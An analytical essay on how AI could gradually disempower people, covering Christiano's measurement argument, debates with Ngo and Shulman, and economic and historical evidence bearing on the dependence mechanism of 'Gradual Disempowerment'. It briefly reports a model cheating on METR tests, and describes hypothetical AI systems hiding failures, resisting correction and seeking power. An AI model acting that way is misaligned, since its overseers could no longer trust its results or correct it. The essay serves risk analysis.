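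The remaining objection is that machine learning does better on some tasks than others for many reasons, so there is no obvious reason to single out measurability. For instance, it works best with huge amounts of data, and a country has at most a few hundred figures for its past economic output. A commenter replied that AI systems would probably overcome the other limitations, and that difficulty with unmeasured goals was the most likely to remain.

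Dantzig's diet counts against the premise that people will leave a failing proxy in place. If it is typical, the measurement mechanism produces only temporary mistakes. Jedlička made a similar point about whole societies in 2026, objecting that gradual scenarios leave out organised resistance. Both objections are strongest when the harm is visible. The objection that machine learning has other limitations is less damaging, because the harm Christiano describes could occur despite them.

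### Do more capable systems still favour easy goals?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubted the starting point of the story. He argued that an AI system would have to anticipate surveys, suppress them and overcome people's objections to hide failures in policing, which requires broad reasoning over long periods. A system capable of that should also be able to learn vague goals, just as people can follow loose instructions after seeing a few examples. If it learned the wrong goal and resisted correction, that would be the familiar problem of a misaligned agent, with no need for a separate theory about measurement.

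Tobias Baumann had raised a similar doubt in 2019, when he called the bias towards measurable goals a limitation of current methods rather than a lasting feature of AI. Christiano agreed that advanced AI need not have this bias, but he was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong, and he said that overcoming the bias would, in a sense, require solving alignment. Jan Kulveit, later the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, also saw some reason for optimism, suggesting that human values might be a complicated mixture of measurable goals and knowledge about the world, in which case good enough proxies could capture them.

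In his reply to Ngo, Christiano said he had not meant to limit the story to narrow systems. The AI systems might understand the world very well, but developers would still choose among them by trial and error. Developers can observe that a system gets good results over a week or a month, but not exactly what it is trying to do. For example, it might have learned to follow the spirit of its instructions, or to do whatever the person instructing it would rate highly. A system that learned either one would get high ratings, so running more tests of the same kind would not show developers which it had learned.

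Ngo answered that developers can only train a system on feedback that is practical to collect many times, but society can put far more work into judging a system already in use, including years of research by thousands of specialists. A system that had never trained against this research would have had little practice in fooling it. Christiano expected a smaller gap between the training feedback and the later evaluations. He thought developers could collect 10,000 historical examples of year-long plans and would keep looking for training methods that also did well in the longer evaluations.

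The exchange changed both positions somewhat. Ngo wrote that he was much more sympathetic to the argument than before, and added a note to his essay saying he no longer fully endorsed his criticism. Christiano thought many details of his story were probably unrealistic. He thought the chance that developers who really tried would get systems with good motives was at least 25 or 50 per cent and at most 50 or 75 per cent.

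The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol shows that general ability alone had not taught the model to care only about the intended goal. But METR detected the cheating by examining the results more closely than the tests did, as Ngo would expect. Evaluators may find cheating harder to detect when a system is better at hiding what it does.

Ngo also questioned whether competition would force institutions to hand over so much control. He noted that the largest technology companies had hundreds of billions of dollars in reserve, and that governments could punish them for causing serious harm. He added that politicians seemed slow to pursue even simple targets such as economic growth, and that millions of systems with different goals might largely cancel one another out. Christiano replied that his argument did not require stronger competition. He argued that organisations with measurable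 goals would get better at achieving them and so control a growing share of resources.

If Ngo is right that capable systems can learn vague goals as easily as measurable ones, the mechanism fails at its first step, at least for advanced AI. If he is right only about competition, the gap between the two kinds of goal may still widen, but people will have more time and freedom to respond.

### Can a half-corrected world last?

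Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, objected that the world in Christiano's first story is unstable. In this story, people have solved enough of the alignment problem to avoid obvious disasters but not enough to get what they want. Shulman expected them to use their fairly aligned AI at once to build better aligned AI and to reverse harms such as the manipulation of social media users. If they had already lost the power to do this, he thought they would lose nearly all control over the future. He could imagine a lasting mix of human and AI control only if it differed by country, so that, for example, the United States and China might fall under the control of their own AI systems while Japan's systems remained under human control.

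A commenter called SoerenMind agreed that the world would probably end up at one extreme or the other, but saw a difficulty with the path to recovery. AI systems that pursue the wrong goal may also do so when people ask them to solve alignment. People could avoid this by checking the proposed solutions, but if checking were easy, supervising the systems would have been fairly easy in the first place. The plan might also work if each generation of AI helped people supervise a slightly more capable one, though SoerenMind called this a big assumption.

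Shulman objects that people could not remain indefinitely in a world of mediocre proxies. If so, the measurement mechanism would be a stage on the way to either recovery or a world worse than the one Christiano described. The outcome depends largely on whether people use the period of partial control to improve their systems, and Clarke's routes give reasons why they might not. Towns that can't agree to stop turning patients away may not agree to replace the software either. But capable AI could also help them see the harm and reach an agreement, which is partly why Shah expected people to solve the problem by default.

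### Does lock-in require AI that seeks power?

A forum user called Mau argued that bad proxies threaten humanity's future only if AI systems also seek power. He checked whether any of Clarke's five routes could work without power-seeking. He thought short-term incentives and ambiguity would cause delay, but saw no reason why they should be much harder to overcome after several centuries. Regulatory capture, in his view, means that the people who control AI have bad values, which better alignment would not fix. Dependency explains why people would keep using AI, but not why they would keep using a bad version of it. He noted that YouTube had changed its recommendation system to learn from human feedback instead of only maximizing clicks. The remaining route, opposition by the AI systems, is a form of power-seeking.

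Christiano largely agreed. In a later remark that Mau quoted under *What failure looks like*, he wrote that "misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in." He still thought measurement problems might keep people from using AI to improve things such as government, but he considered this a missed opportunity and compared it to the failures of the education system.

Mau's argument is weak on dependency because it assumes that people remain able to identify and fix problems with the AI they rely on. Clarke's routes can together remove that ability. For example, ambiguity could keep people from noticing that the clinics make them sicker until no independent doctors are left to tell them. The YouTube example also shows only that a company can replace one proxy with another, since viewers' feedback is still a proxy for what is good for them. Even so, it is hard to see why nobody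 would discover and correct the problem over several centuries unless something actively hid it or prevented a response.

Mau's objection thus leaves the first half of the measurement mechanism intact, but a permanent loss of influence needs another cause. Power-seeking AI is one candidate. David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued for another in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025. He argued that people become economically obsolete and politically marginal.

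## What changes when institutions no longer need people?

Duvenaud's claim that people become economically obsolete and politically marginal describes the dependence mechanism. Kulveit and colleagues, who presented a version of *Gradual Disempowerment* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, argue for it in six claims:

1. Societal systems broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
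2. People keep these systems aligned through explicit control and implicit alignment.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful outcomes, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If misalignment grows, especially in several systems at once, people will probably end up disempowered, and may even be unable to secure their own survival.

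The argument depends mostly on the third claim. This claim is hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has ever seen an economy, state or culture that did not need people. Even the most cruel regimes needed farmers and soldiers.

### Wages as spending power

The coffee trade serves people because they earn money to spend, and much of the United States economy works the same way. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures showing that consumer spending there makes up about 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), and that the labour share, the part of GDP that goes to workers, has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. People therefore account for most of both demand and supply.

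If AI does most of the work, workers no longer receive most of the income. Unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale, households can buy less, and sellers turn to customers who can pay more, such as AI-run businesses. People's explicit control over institutions also weakens, because a company can use AI to replace strikers, and a harmful industry can use it to replace people who refuse to work there.

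Earlier machines did not have this effect because they took over narrow tasks, and workers could move on to harder ones. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but someone still has to know which sum to do. If AI can also do the harder tasks, workers may have no other work to move to.

The labour share has been less stable than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) cites official US figures showing a fall from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) puts the decline since the 1960 peak at about 19 per cent. Americans on average still became richer over those decades, so a falling share does not have to mean falling wages.

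### When wages fall

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how wages change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into small tasks of varying complexity. Machines can do every task below a level of complexity that rises over time. The economy needs all the tasks, so a shortage of one holds back the rest.

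Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital, such as machines and computers, and L the amount of labour. On a task that machines can do, a unit of capital and a unit of labour produce the same output. Labour is scarce as long as K/L is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ), and a unit of labour then earns more than a unit of capital. If Φ rises past that point, so few tasks require people that some workers compete with machines, and the wage for a unit of labour falls to what a unit of capital earns.

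The formula gives the following figures for a hypothetical economy with ten units of capital per unit of labour and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, meaning that tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
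| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation affects wages in two ways. It makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the tasks that still need people, and it crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers their pay. Here the first effect is stronger until machines can do about 70 per cent of tasks, so wages rise up to that point even though labour's share of income falls. Wages then fall, losing nearly all their gains by the time machines can do 90 per cent of tasks.

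The table holds capital fixed, but automation also makes investment more profitable, and more capital makes labour scarcer again. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Suppose some tasks always remain for people, but their share of all tasks shrinks at a steady rate. With the values in their simulations, wages collapse if this rate is above 18 per cent a year. Below 9 per cent, wages grow as fast as output. Between the two, wages keep growing but more slowly than output, so the labour share tends to zero. (The paper's formal statement gives a labour share of one in this middle case, but its own growth rates imply zero.)

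Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios of automation. When the share of tasks left to people shrinks by only 1 per cent a year, output and wages both grow by about 2 per cent a year. When machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. When full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, machines quickly take over many tasks but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse at first and begin to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has accumulated.

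Kulveit and colleagues include a graph inspired by these simulations, in which wages rise and then collapse as the share of tasks left to people falls to zero. The collapse depends on the share reaching zero, since wages end up growing in both scenarios where some tasks always remain. People could also reserve some jobs for themselves on purpose. Korinek and Suh give the examples of priests and judges, and find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

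In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do any kind of work with enough computing power, or compute, and that compute grows without limit. In his model, AI eventually takes over all bottleneck work, meaning work the economy cannot grow without, such as producing energy. People may keep some supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. No employer will pay a worker more than it would cost to replace her with compute, so wages have a ceiling. Output keeps growing without limit, so labour's share of income tends to zero.

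Total wages nevertheless never fall below their level before AGI. Suppose a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced as much as they did before AGI. If they had been earning less than that amount in the AGI economy, their move would raise total output. But competitive markets already maximize output, so the workers must have been earning at least that amount.

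Wages can still collapse. In the table, the wage falls by nearly four-fifths from its peak, back to its level before machines could do any work. Restrepo's comparison also starts from an economy with no compute. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, therefore doubt that his result applies to today's workers, who already live in a partly automated economy and could lose some of their gains from automation. They add that wages have historically fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

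Restrepo's argument also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If AI companies also need land or minerals, the zone without AGI has to compete with them for these resources. In the table's economy, if a tenth of all income went to a resource in fixed supply, wages under full automation would end about 21 per cent below where they started. Korinek and Suh find that such a resource makes wages peak after about ten years even in their slowest scenario. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the combined total of wages and income from scarce resources would still rise, though this helps workers only if they own some of those resources.

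Restrepo also assumes that competition makes employers pay workers the full value of what they add to output. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI companies could gain enough political power to pay workers less than that.

A falling labour share requires much weaker assumptions. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the labour share falls whenever the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is greater than 1, meaning that employers readily replace one with the other. Wages fall only if the elasticity passes a second threshold, above existing estimates. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that further automation would lower the labour share and raise average wages, though some sectors could lose. Both results apply to economies where people still do much of the work.

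These economic models therefore support relative disempowerment more strongly than absolute disempowerment. Workers' share of income can shrink in all of them, but their wages can collapse only if automation outpaces investment or leaves almost no tasks to people, or if a scarce resource limits economic growth.

### Taxes, soldiers and votes

States need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need made states more responsive to their citizens. A government that wants a motivated army and a skilled workforce has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Dictators depend on people too, because someone has to staff the secret police. Even a loyal force may turn on a ruler who harms its members' families.

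AI could weaken each of these ties. Companies that run on AI would pay a larger share of taxes. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and officials can soften an order they think unjust, but automated weapons and offices might carry out their instructions regardless. AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it starts, which would remove the threat of revolt. Laws that AI systems draft and interpret might become so complicated that citizens could no longer use them without AI help.

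A hypothetical state shows how the tie through taxes could fail. The state spends a fraction c of its revenue on services for citizens, and it keeps the services only if ending them would cost it more. Citizens' work provides a fraction s of revenue, and citizens can withhold a fraction w of that, for example by striking. Because citizens can vote, officials would give up a fraction v of revenue to avoid losing the next election. The state keeps the services if s × w + v is greater than c.

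Suppose that c is 0.20 and w is 0.5.

| Revenue share from citizens' work (s) | What citizens can withhold (s × w) | Force of votes (v) | Total | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | Kept |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | Ended |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | Ended |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Kept |

Without effective votes, the services end once s falls to 0.4. When s is 0.2, a vote term v of 0.15 restores them. The state knows throughout what citizens want, so no measurement failure explains the loss of services. Votes of this strength can't fully replace work, because the services end again if s drops to 0.1. If citizens' work provided no revenue (s = 0), v would have to exceed 0.20.

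The result also depends on why s falls. Suppose revenue is 100, of which citizens' work provides 60, and the services cost 20. Citizens can withhold 30, so the services survive. If taxes on AI raise revenue to 600 while citizens' work still provides 60, s falls from 0.6 to 0.1, but citizens can still withhold 30. The services survive if they still cost 20 but end if AI companies bid up the price of land and electricity until the services cost more than 30. If total wages do not fall, as Restrepo expects, citizens may keep the services even as the labour share shrinks. They would have little say over the other 540, which is relative disempowerment.

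Real officials may also keep clinics open out of conviction or habit, which the condition leaves out. The dependence mechanism works only if these motives are too weak to make up for the lost need for people.

### Ideas that no longer need human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a set of ideas, practices and values, some of which spread better than others. A recipe or a way of settling disputes spreads because it helps the people who use it. Other ideas spread by exploiting people's weaknesses or through coercion. Until now, both kinds have needed people to hold them and pass them on. A creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others, which roughly limited the harm it could do.

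AI systems can now also write, recommend and pass on ideas. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to present itself as Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and these texts became part of the training data for later models. Even models from other companies took on a similar character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues consider the actual harm small, but see Sydney as an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily. People did much of the spreading, though, because they found Sydney fascinating.

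The speed of change could matter even if people remained the main audience. Societies took decades to learn to cope with spam and addictive social media. AI could generate and test new conspiracy theories or political slogans much faster than people learn to resist them.

It is also harder to tell when a culture has stopped serving people, because culture shapes what they want. People who grew up with AI companions might not miss the friendships their grandparents valued. Kulveit and colleagues reply that one can still compare how different cultures affect human welfare.

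The dependence mechanism is less convincing for culture than for the economy or the state. An official who no longer needs taxpayers has a reason to close their clinic, but a film studio has no similar reason to stop pleasing its audience as long as people choose and pay for what they watch. That would change if people lost their spending power, or if AI systems did most of the choosing for them. Much of the risk to culture therefore comes from the economy.

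### Why institutions would replace people

A company whose managers check every decision may lose customers to one that lets AI decide immediately. Training an accountant takes years, while another copy of an AI system needs only the compute to run it. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social contributions for their staff, but few comparable rules apply to AI.

Expectations can speed up the process. If students believe that AI will do most accounting by the time they graduate, fewer of them will study it. Companies will then struggle to find accountants and have another reason to use AI.

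Governments face similar pressures. A state that relies on human officers and planners may fear falling behind a rival that replaces them with AI. Rulers may also like officials who never take bribes, build a following of their own or object to an order.

Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with fully autonomous AI. Such teams could win because they are more efficient, even if the people in them have adopted values or beliefs from the AI that are not really their own. The work could then move away from what people value while people still appear to be doing it.

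The strength of these pressures depends on cost. Thompson and colleagues note that AI still costs far more than people on many tasks. They cite a 2024 study of computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images, which estimated that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. That estimate covers only one kind of AI, but it shows that companies may not automate a task as soon as they can. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled, people might keep the long tail of tasks that sustains wages in Korinek and Suh's model.

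### Remedies that shift the burden

The three systems may not keep one another in check. If workers lose their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay every citizen an income, but Kulveit and colleagues object that this would leave the state, rather than the economy, to protect people. Citizens would depend on the government for their income, and the government would have less reason to listen to them because it would no longer depend on their taxes.

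In the hypothetical state, these payments would not raise s. Any tax citizens paid on them would only return the state's own money, and threatening to withhold it would give citizens no leverage because the state could stop the payments. The payments would restore citizens' spending power, but they would last only if citizens had enough voting power to defend them.

*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. It warns that states that earn most of their revenue from taxing AI will lose the incentive to look after citizens, so it urges governments to pass the tax before this happens. But a successful token tax would make the state depend more on AI revenue. Passing it early helps only if later governments cannot easily redirect the money.

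Wider ownership is another option. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns among everyone. If each citizen owned a share directly, her income would not depend on the next government budget, though she would still need a state that protected her property. But Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that owning capital may not preserve power during rapid growth. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

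Other remedies shift the burden differently. A state that protects people from manipulative AI content gains more control over what they read and hear. Giving voters more power over the state makes the state more vulnerable to whoever can manipulate voters. One system's influence on another can also be harmful from the start, as when tobacco companies used their wealth for decades to shape laws and public attitudes.

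Limits on AI also have a cost, so companies have a reason to evade them and countries have a reason to abandon them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries accept this cost, the countries with the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence.

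## Do institutions serve people because they need them?

The dependence mechanism rests on the historical claim by Kulveit and colleagues that societal systems have kept serving people "only because of the necessity of human participation." If they are right, we should expect a state that can fund itself without its citizens to give them less say or worse services, and people whose work nobody needs to fare worse than people whom employers compete to hire. Nobody has observed a state that needs no people at all, but we can look at states that get most of their revenue from oil, and at how countries treat pensioners, children and people too disabled to work.

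### States that live on oil

A rentier state relies largely on payments from abroad, usually for oil, instead of taxes on its own people. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy, who observed that such a government can grow without taxing its citizens. It has the money to buy off pressure groups and coerce dissidents, and little need to bargain with either. Later writers described this as "no representation without taxation," reversing an old slogan.

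In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross published what Smith and Waldner call a landmark study of this link, and many later statistical comparisons have found that dictatorships with more oil are less likely to become democracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), arguing that oil-rich countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. They instead compared each country with itself over time, using records from 163 countries between 1800 and 2006, and found no tendency for oil to make a country less democratic. Among 53 countries that relied heavily on oil or minerals, resource wealth and democracy moved in opposite directions in only eight.

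Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. The oil producers among the 53 countries became more democratic on average, but countries without oil became much more so, and Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country plots left out that comparison. Their models of all 163 countries included countries without oil but assumed that oil had the same effect throughout two centuries, which hid a change in that effect. No country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments then seized the companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate the state's share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

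The yearly chance that a country would become a democracy barely depended on oil before 1980, but it did afterwards:

| Period | Under $100 of oil per person | Over $100 | Under $500 | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 3.51% | 0.74% |

At the later rates, a country with less than $100 of oil per person would have had a 56 per cent chance of at least one transition over the 22 years, compared with 29 per cent for a country with more.

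Oil income has a smaller estimated effect on how democratic a country is than on whether it becomes a democracy. Andersen and Ross used a 100-point scale with an average score of 45.7. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person (one standard deviation) lowered a country's score by about 1 point over five years if they assumed that the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if they assumed 1984. They think these models understate the effect, because other studies find that oil keeps dictatorships in place but does not, on average, weaken democracies. They concede they cannot prove that the nationalisations caused the change.

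Other researchers doubt that there is a general effect. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on any of three measures of democracy and civil liberty. Smith and Waldner argue that the resource curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic, and those in Africa and Southeast Asia have had mixed outcomes. Even the pattern in the Gulf monarchies may reflect survivorship bias. If small monarchies without oil tended to be absorbed by larger neighbours, they are missing from the comparison, which makes oil look like the cause of autocracy. After correcting for this, Smith and Waldner found no evidence of a curse.

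Even the larger estimates only partly support the dependence mechanism. They concern how much say citizens have, and a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may still look after them. Kuwait and Qatar give their citizens free health care and schooling and employ many of them in the public sector, which is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment. Oil has also been found not to weaken democracies on average. Norway and Canada, for example, held free elections before they grew rich in oil and still hold them. Lack of dependence may prevent people from gaining the vote, but not take it from those who already have it.

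However, every oil state so far has needed people for something. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues and, as the sociologist Theda Skocpol observed, no alliance with any independent social class. He fell in 1979, after strikes by oil workers had cut off most of Iran's exports. A state funded by automated companies and policed by machines would have no such workers to fear. But a state whose AI companies paid little tax would still have to rely on its citizens, since oil had no clear effect while foreign companies kept the profits.

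### Soldiers, pupils and voters

Tilly argues that states became more responsive because their rulers needed resources for war. A European king who wanted to fight needed money, food and recruits, and his subjects could hide their grain, dodge the recruiting officer or riot. Many rulers found it easier to bargain, and they granted assemblies, courts and legal rights in return for steady taxes. Conscription later forced them to bargain with far more people. In a 1985 essay Tilly added that many newer states had acquired their military organisation from abroad, so their rulers had skipped much of this bargaining and their armies faced fewer restraints.

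The history of voting fits this account only loosely. In 1918, after four years of war, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, many of whom had fought without it, and to most women over 30. But New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers. Prussia conscripted its young men from 1814, but from 1849 until 1918 it divided voters into three classes according to the taxes they paid. The class that paid the most chose as many electors as the class that paid the least, which contained more than four-fifths of all voters. Prussia gave poor men little say even though it needed them to fight, and gave influence to the people whose money it needed. That precedent is discouraging if the owners of AI companies come to pay most of the tax.

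Kulveit and colleagues also treat universal schooling as a response to the state's need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers, and they cite a 2022 study by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. But Paglayan argues that many governments expanded primary schooling after outbreaks of mass violence, to teach the children of potential rebels to obey. On her account, schooling is still evidence that states depended on people, in this case not to revolt, but schools built for this purpose weren't giving pupils what they or their parents wanted. If Paglayan is right, AI surveillance could serve part of the purpose schools once served, even if employers still needed educated workers.

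Schools can have effects that rulers did not intend. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. The Soviet Union also educated its whole population, but held no competitive elections for most of its history.

States and employers have often depended heavily on people and still treated them terribly. The cotton planters of the American South depended completely on enslaved workers, who could not leave and risked brutal punishment if they refused to work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work, but they cannot vote, and employers can usually replace a worker who complains. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold what others need. This is why the earlier example counted only the state revenue that citizens could withhold.

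### People whose work nobody needs

Pensioners, children and people with severe disabilities do little paid work, and many states protect them anyway. The United States spends about a fifth of its federal budget on Social Security, which mostly pays pensions. A theory that people receive care only while someone needs their work cannot explain this on its own.

Votes partly explain why governments protect pensioners. Older people turn out at high rates, children can't vote, and since 1974 the official poverty rate in the United States has been lower among people over 65 than among children. If votes protect pensioners, they could also protect the rest of the population after their work had lost its value. That protection would last as long as elections decided what governments do, and the oil-rich democracies offer some hope that elections would continue to do so.

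Non-workers today rely partly on the leverage of relatives who work. A carpenter accepts taxes that pay for his mother's pension and his daughter's school, and he has some power to insist on both because people need carpenters. If machines did the carpentry, the family's only leverage would be its votes. The protection of non-workers today is therefore weak evidence of how they would be treated in a society where almost nobody works.

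Institutions also serve some people who aren't working because they once worked or will work later. Employers have a reason to want schools because schools prepare future workers. Germany introduced old-age pensions in 1889 under Otto von Bismarck, who hoped to draw workers away from the socialists, so the pensions were meant to win the loyalty of people who were still working. A worker who saw the government abandon her parents would expect the same treatment later. These reasons would weaken if few people ever worked.

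None of them explains why a state should care for someone who has been severely disabled since birth, will never work and cannot vote. A parent's vote may help, but plenty of voters with no such relative also support this care because they think it is right. Of the four explanations, only moral norms would apply unchanged if most people became unnecessary. But norms can also collapse. Nazi propaganda presented disabled people as a burden on everyone who worked, and between January 1940 and August 1941 the regime murdered about 70,000 patients from hospitals and care homes in a central programme. Hitler stopped that programme after families and clergymen protested, but the killing continued by other means. The protesters had some influence because the government was at war and needed their support.

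The counterexamples do show that "only" is too strong. Votes and norms protect people whose work nobody needs, though there is no example yet of them doing so in a society where hardly anyone's work is needed. The cost of supporting these people may also matter less in future. Supporting a fifth of the population is a heavy burden on the other four-fifths, but a much richer automated economy could provide the same standard of care with a smaller share of its output.

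### Living on capital or public payments

One response to the dependence mechanism is that everyone could live as shareholders do now. People who own enough shares or land don't need wages, so it matters little to them whether employers need workers. Kulveit and colleagues accept that capital or public payments could keep people comfortable while labour's share of income fell towards zero, but they expect people's role in economic decisions to shrink.

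Beren Millidge's argument about England's landed aristocracy suggests that owners can fall behind the people, or machines, that create new wealth. This could happen without theft or confiscation. Suppose people own 90 of the world's 100 units of capital, and AI-run companies that no person controls own the other 10. All capital earns 10 per cent a year. The companies reinvest everything, while people reinvest 6 points of that return and spend the other 4.

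| Years | People's capital | Companies' capital | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 1,658 | 1,174 | 59% |
| 100 | 30,537 | 137,806 | 18% |

After a century people are over 300 times richer but own less than a fifth of the total. If they had owned all the companies at the start, their share would have stayed at 100 per cent however much they spent. The objection therefore holds only if some capital escapes human ownership or managers ignore the owners' wishes. Kulveit and colleagues think that some AI systems may in effect come to own themselves. Lawmakers could forbid this, but companies might then move abroad.

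Ownership is also very unequal. The richest tenth of American households hold roughly nine-tenths of the shares that households own, so most people would need payments from the state or a share in a public fund. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built with oil money. In 2016, after low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend has to compete with other spending in each year's budget. Residents could not stop the cut, but they kept a dividend, which is some evidence that voters can defend such a payment.

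### How well institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues call present societal systems "fairly aligned" in their main text but claim only "some degree of alignment" in a footnote. People have less to lose if the alignment is weaker. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published an analysis of 1,779 proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002. After accounting for the preferences of the rich and organised interest groups, they found that the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect on whether a proposal became policy. Critics replied that the rich and the middle class agree on most issues and that, when they disagree, each gets its way about half the time.

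If Gilens and Page are right, the premise that governments have served people because they needed them is harder to defend. American workers paid taxes, staffed offices and served in the army throughout the years the two studied, but being needed gave them little say over policy. It may still have brought them wages, roads and schools. AI could therefore still disempower people who start with little influence, because they can lose wages and schools as well, but that argument can't rest on the claim that need kept governments responsive.

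The scenario would also be more dangerous for a society that was already getting worse at noticing and fixing its problems, because it would have less time to respond than one that did both well. People can only steer institutions that they understand well enough to criticise. The US National Center for Education Statistics found that the share of American adults with the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023. Literacy is only a rough guide to political judgement, and the trend proves nothing about AI.

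### Whether people would resist

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out organised resistance. He expects the public response to change the technology's course, sometimes before the technology arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. In the same way, a widely believed prediction that AI will make people powerless could prevent itself from coming true if it led enough people to vote, strike or regulate. He calls a sharp break of this sort a "social singularity," as distinct from the technological singularity that writers on AI usually mean.

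Jedlička's historical cases show that people resist machines when their living is at stake. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing riots of the 1830s. He writes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. The government sent thousands of soldiers against the textile workers. The farm labourers did better. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on their old scale. Jedlička's recent examples include the 2023 strike in which the Writers Guild of America won rules on AI from the film studios.

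The writers could win because the studios needed scripts and no machine could yet supply them. Jedlička's best modern example of resistance is therefore also an example of employers depending on workers. It suggests that people have the most power to slow automation before it happens, when the harm is hardest to see. He points out that the workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled and may organise better than weavers could. That helps as long as employers need them. A protest by people whom nobody needs would have to rely on votes, sympathy or force, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make force less effective.

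Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has strong employment protection and stricter AI laws, China's government tightly controls deployment and public debate, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Some countries could keep people important while others do not. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that the countries that keep people important will fall behind in wealth and military power. But the gap could be small or large, and a country can lag for a long time without a rival conquering it.

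His paper does not forecast what will happen or claim that resistance would succeed. He accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that people could gradually lose influence for years before unrest interrupted it. His objection is a stronger reason to doubt a smooth decline than to doubt a bad outcome.

### Signs that dependence is falling

Labour's share of income is the most common measure of how much an economy relies on people. The American share fell by about nine points between 1987 and 2019, but public services did not retreat. Congress added prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, in 2003, and extended health insurance to millions more people in 2010. This is weak evidence about what would happen if the share fell to ten per cent, because most voters still had jobs and most taxes still came from work.

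The fall before 2019 also came too early for chatbots to have caused it. Economists blame earlier automation, trade, weaker unions and the market power of large companies, and a further fall today could have the same causes. National accounts do not show AI's earnings separately, because they count the profits of a company that runs on AI as income from capital, like the profits of an oil well. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring AI's share of GDP as a separate category, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision.

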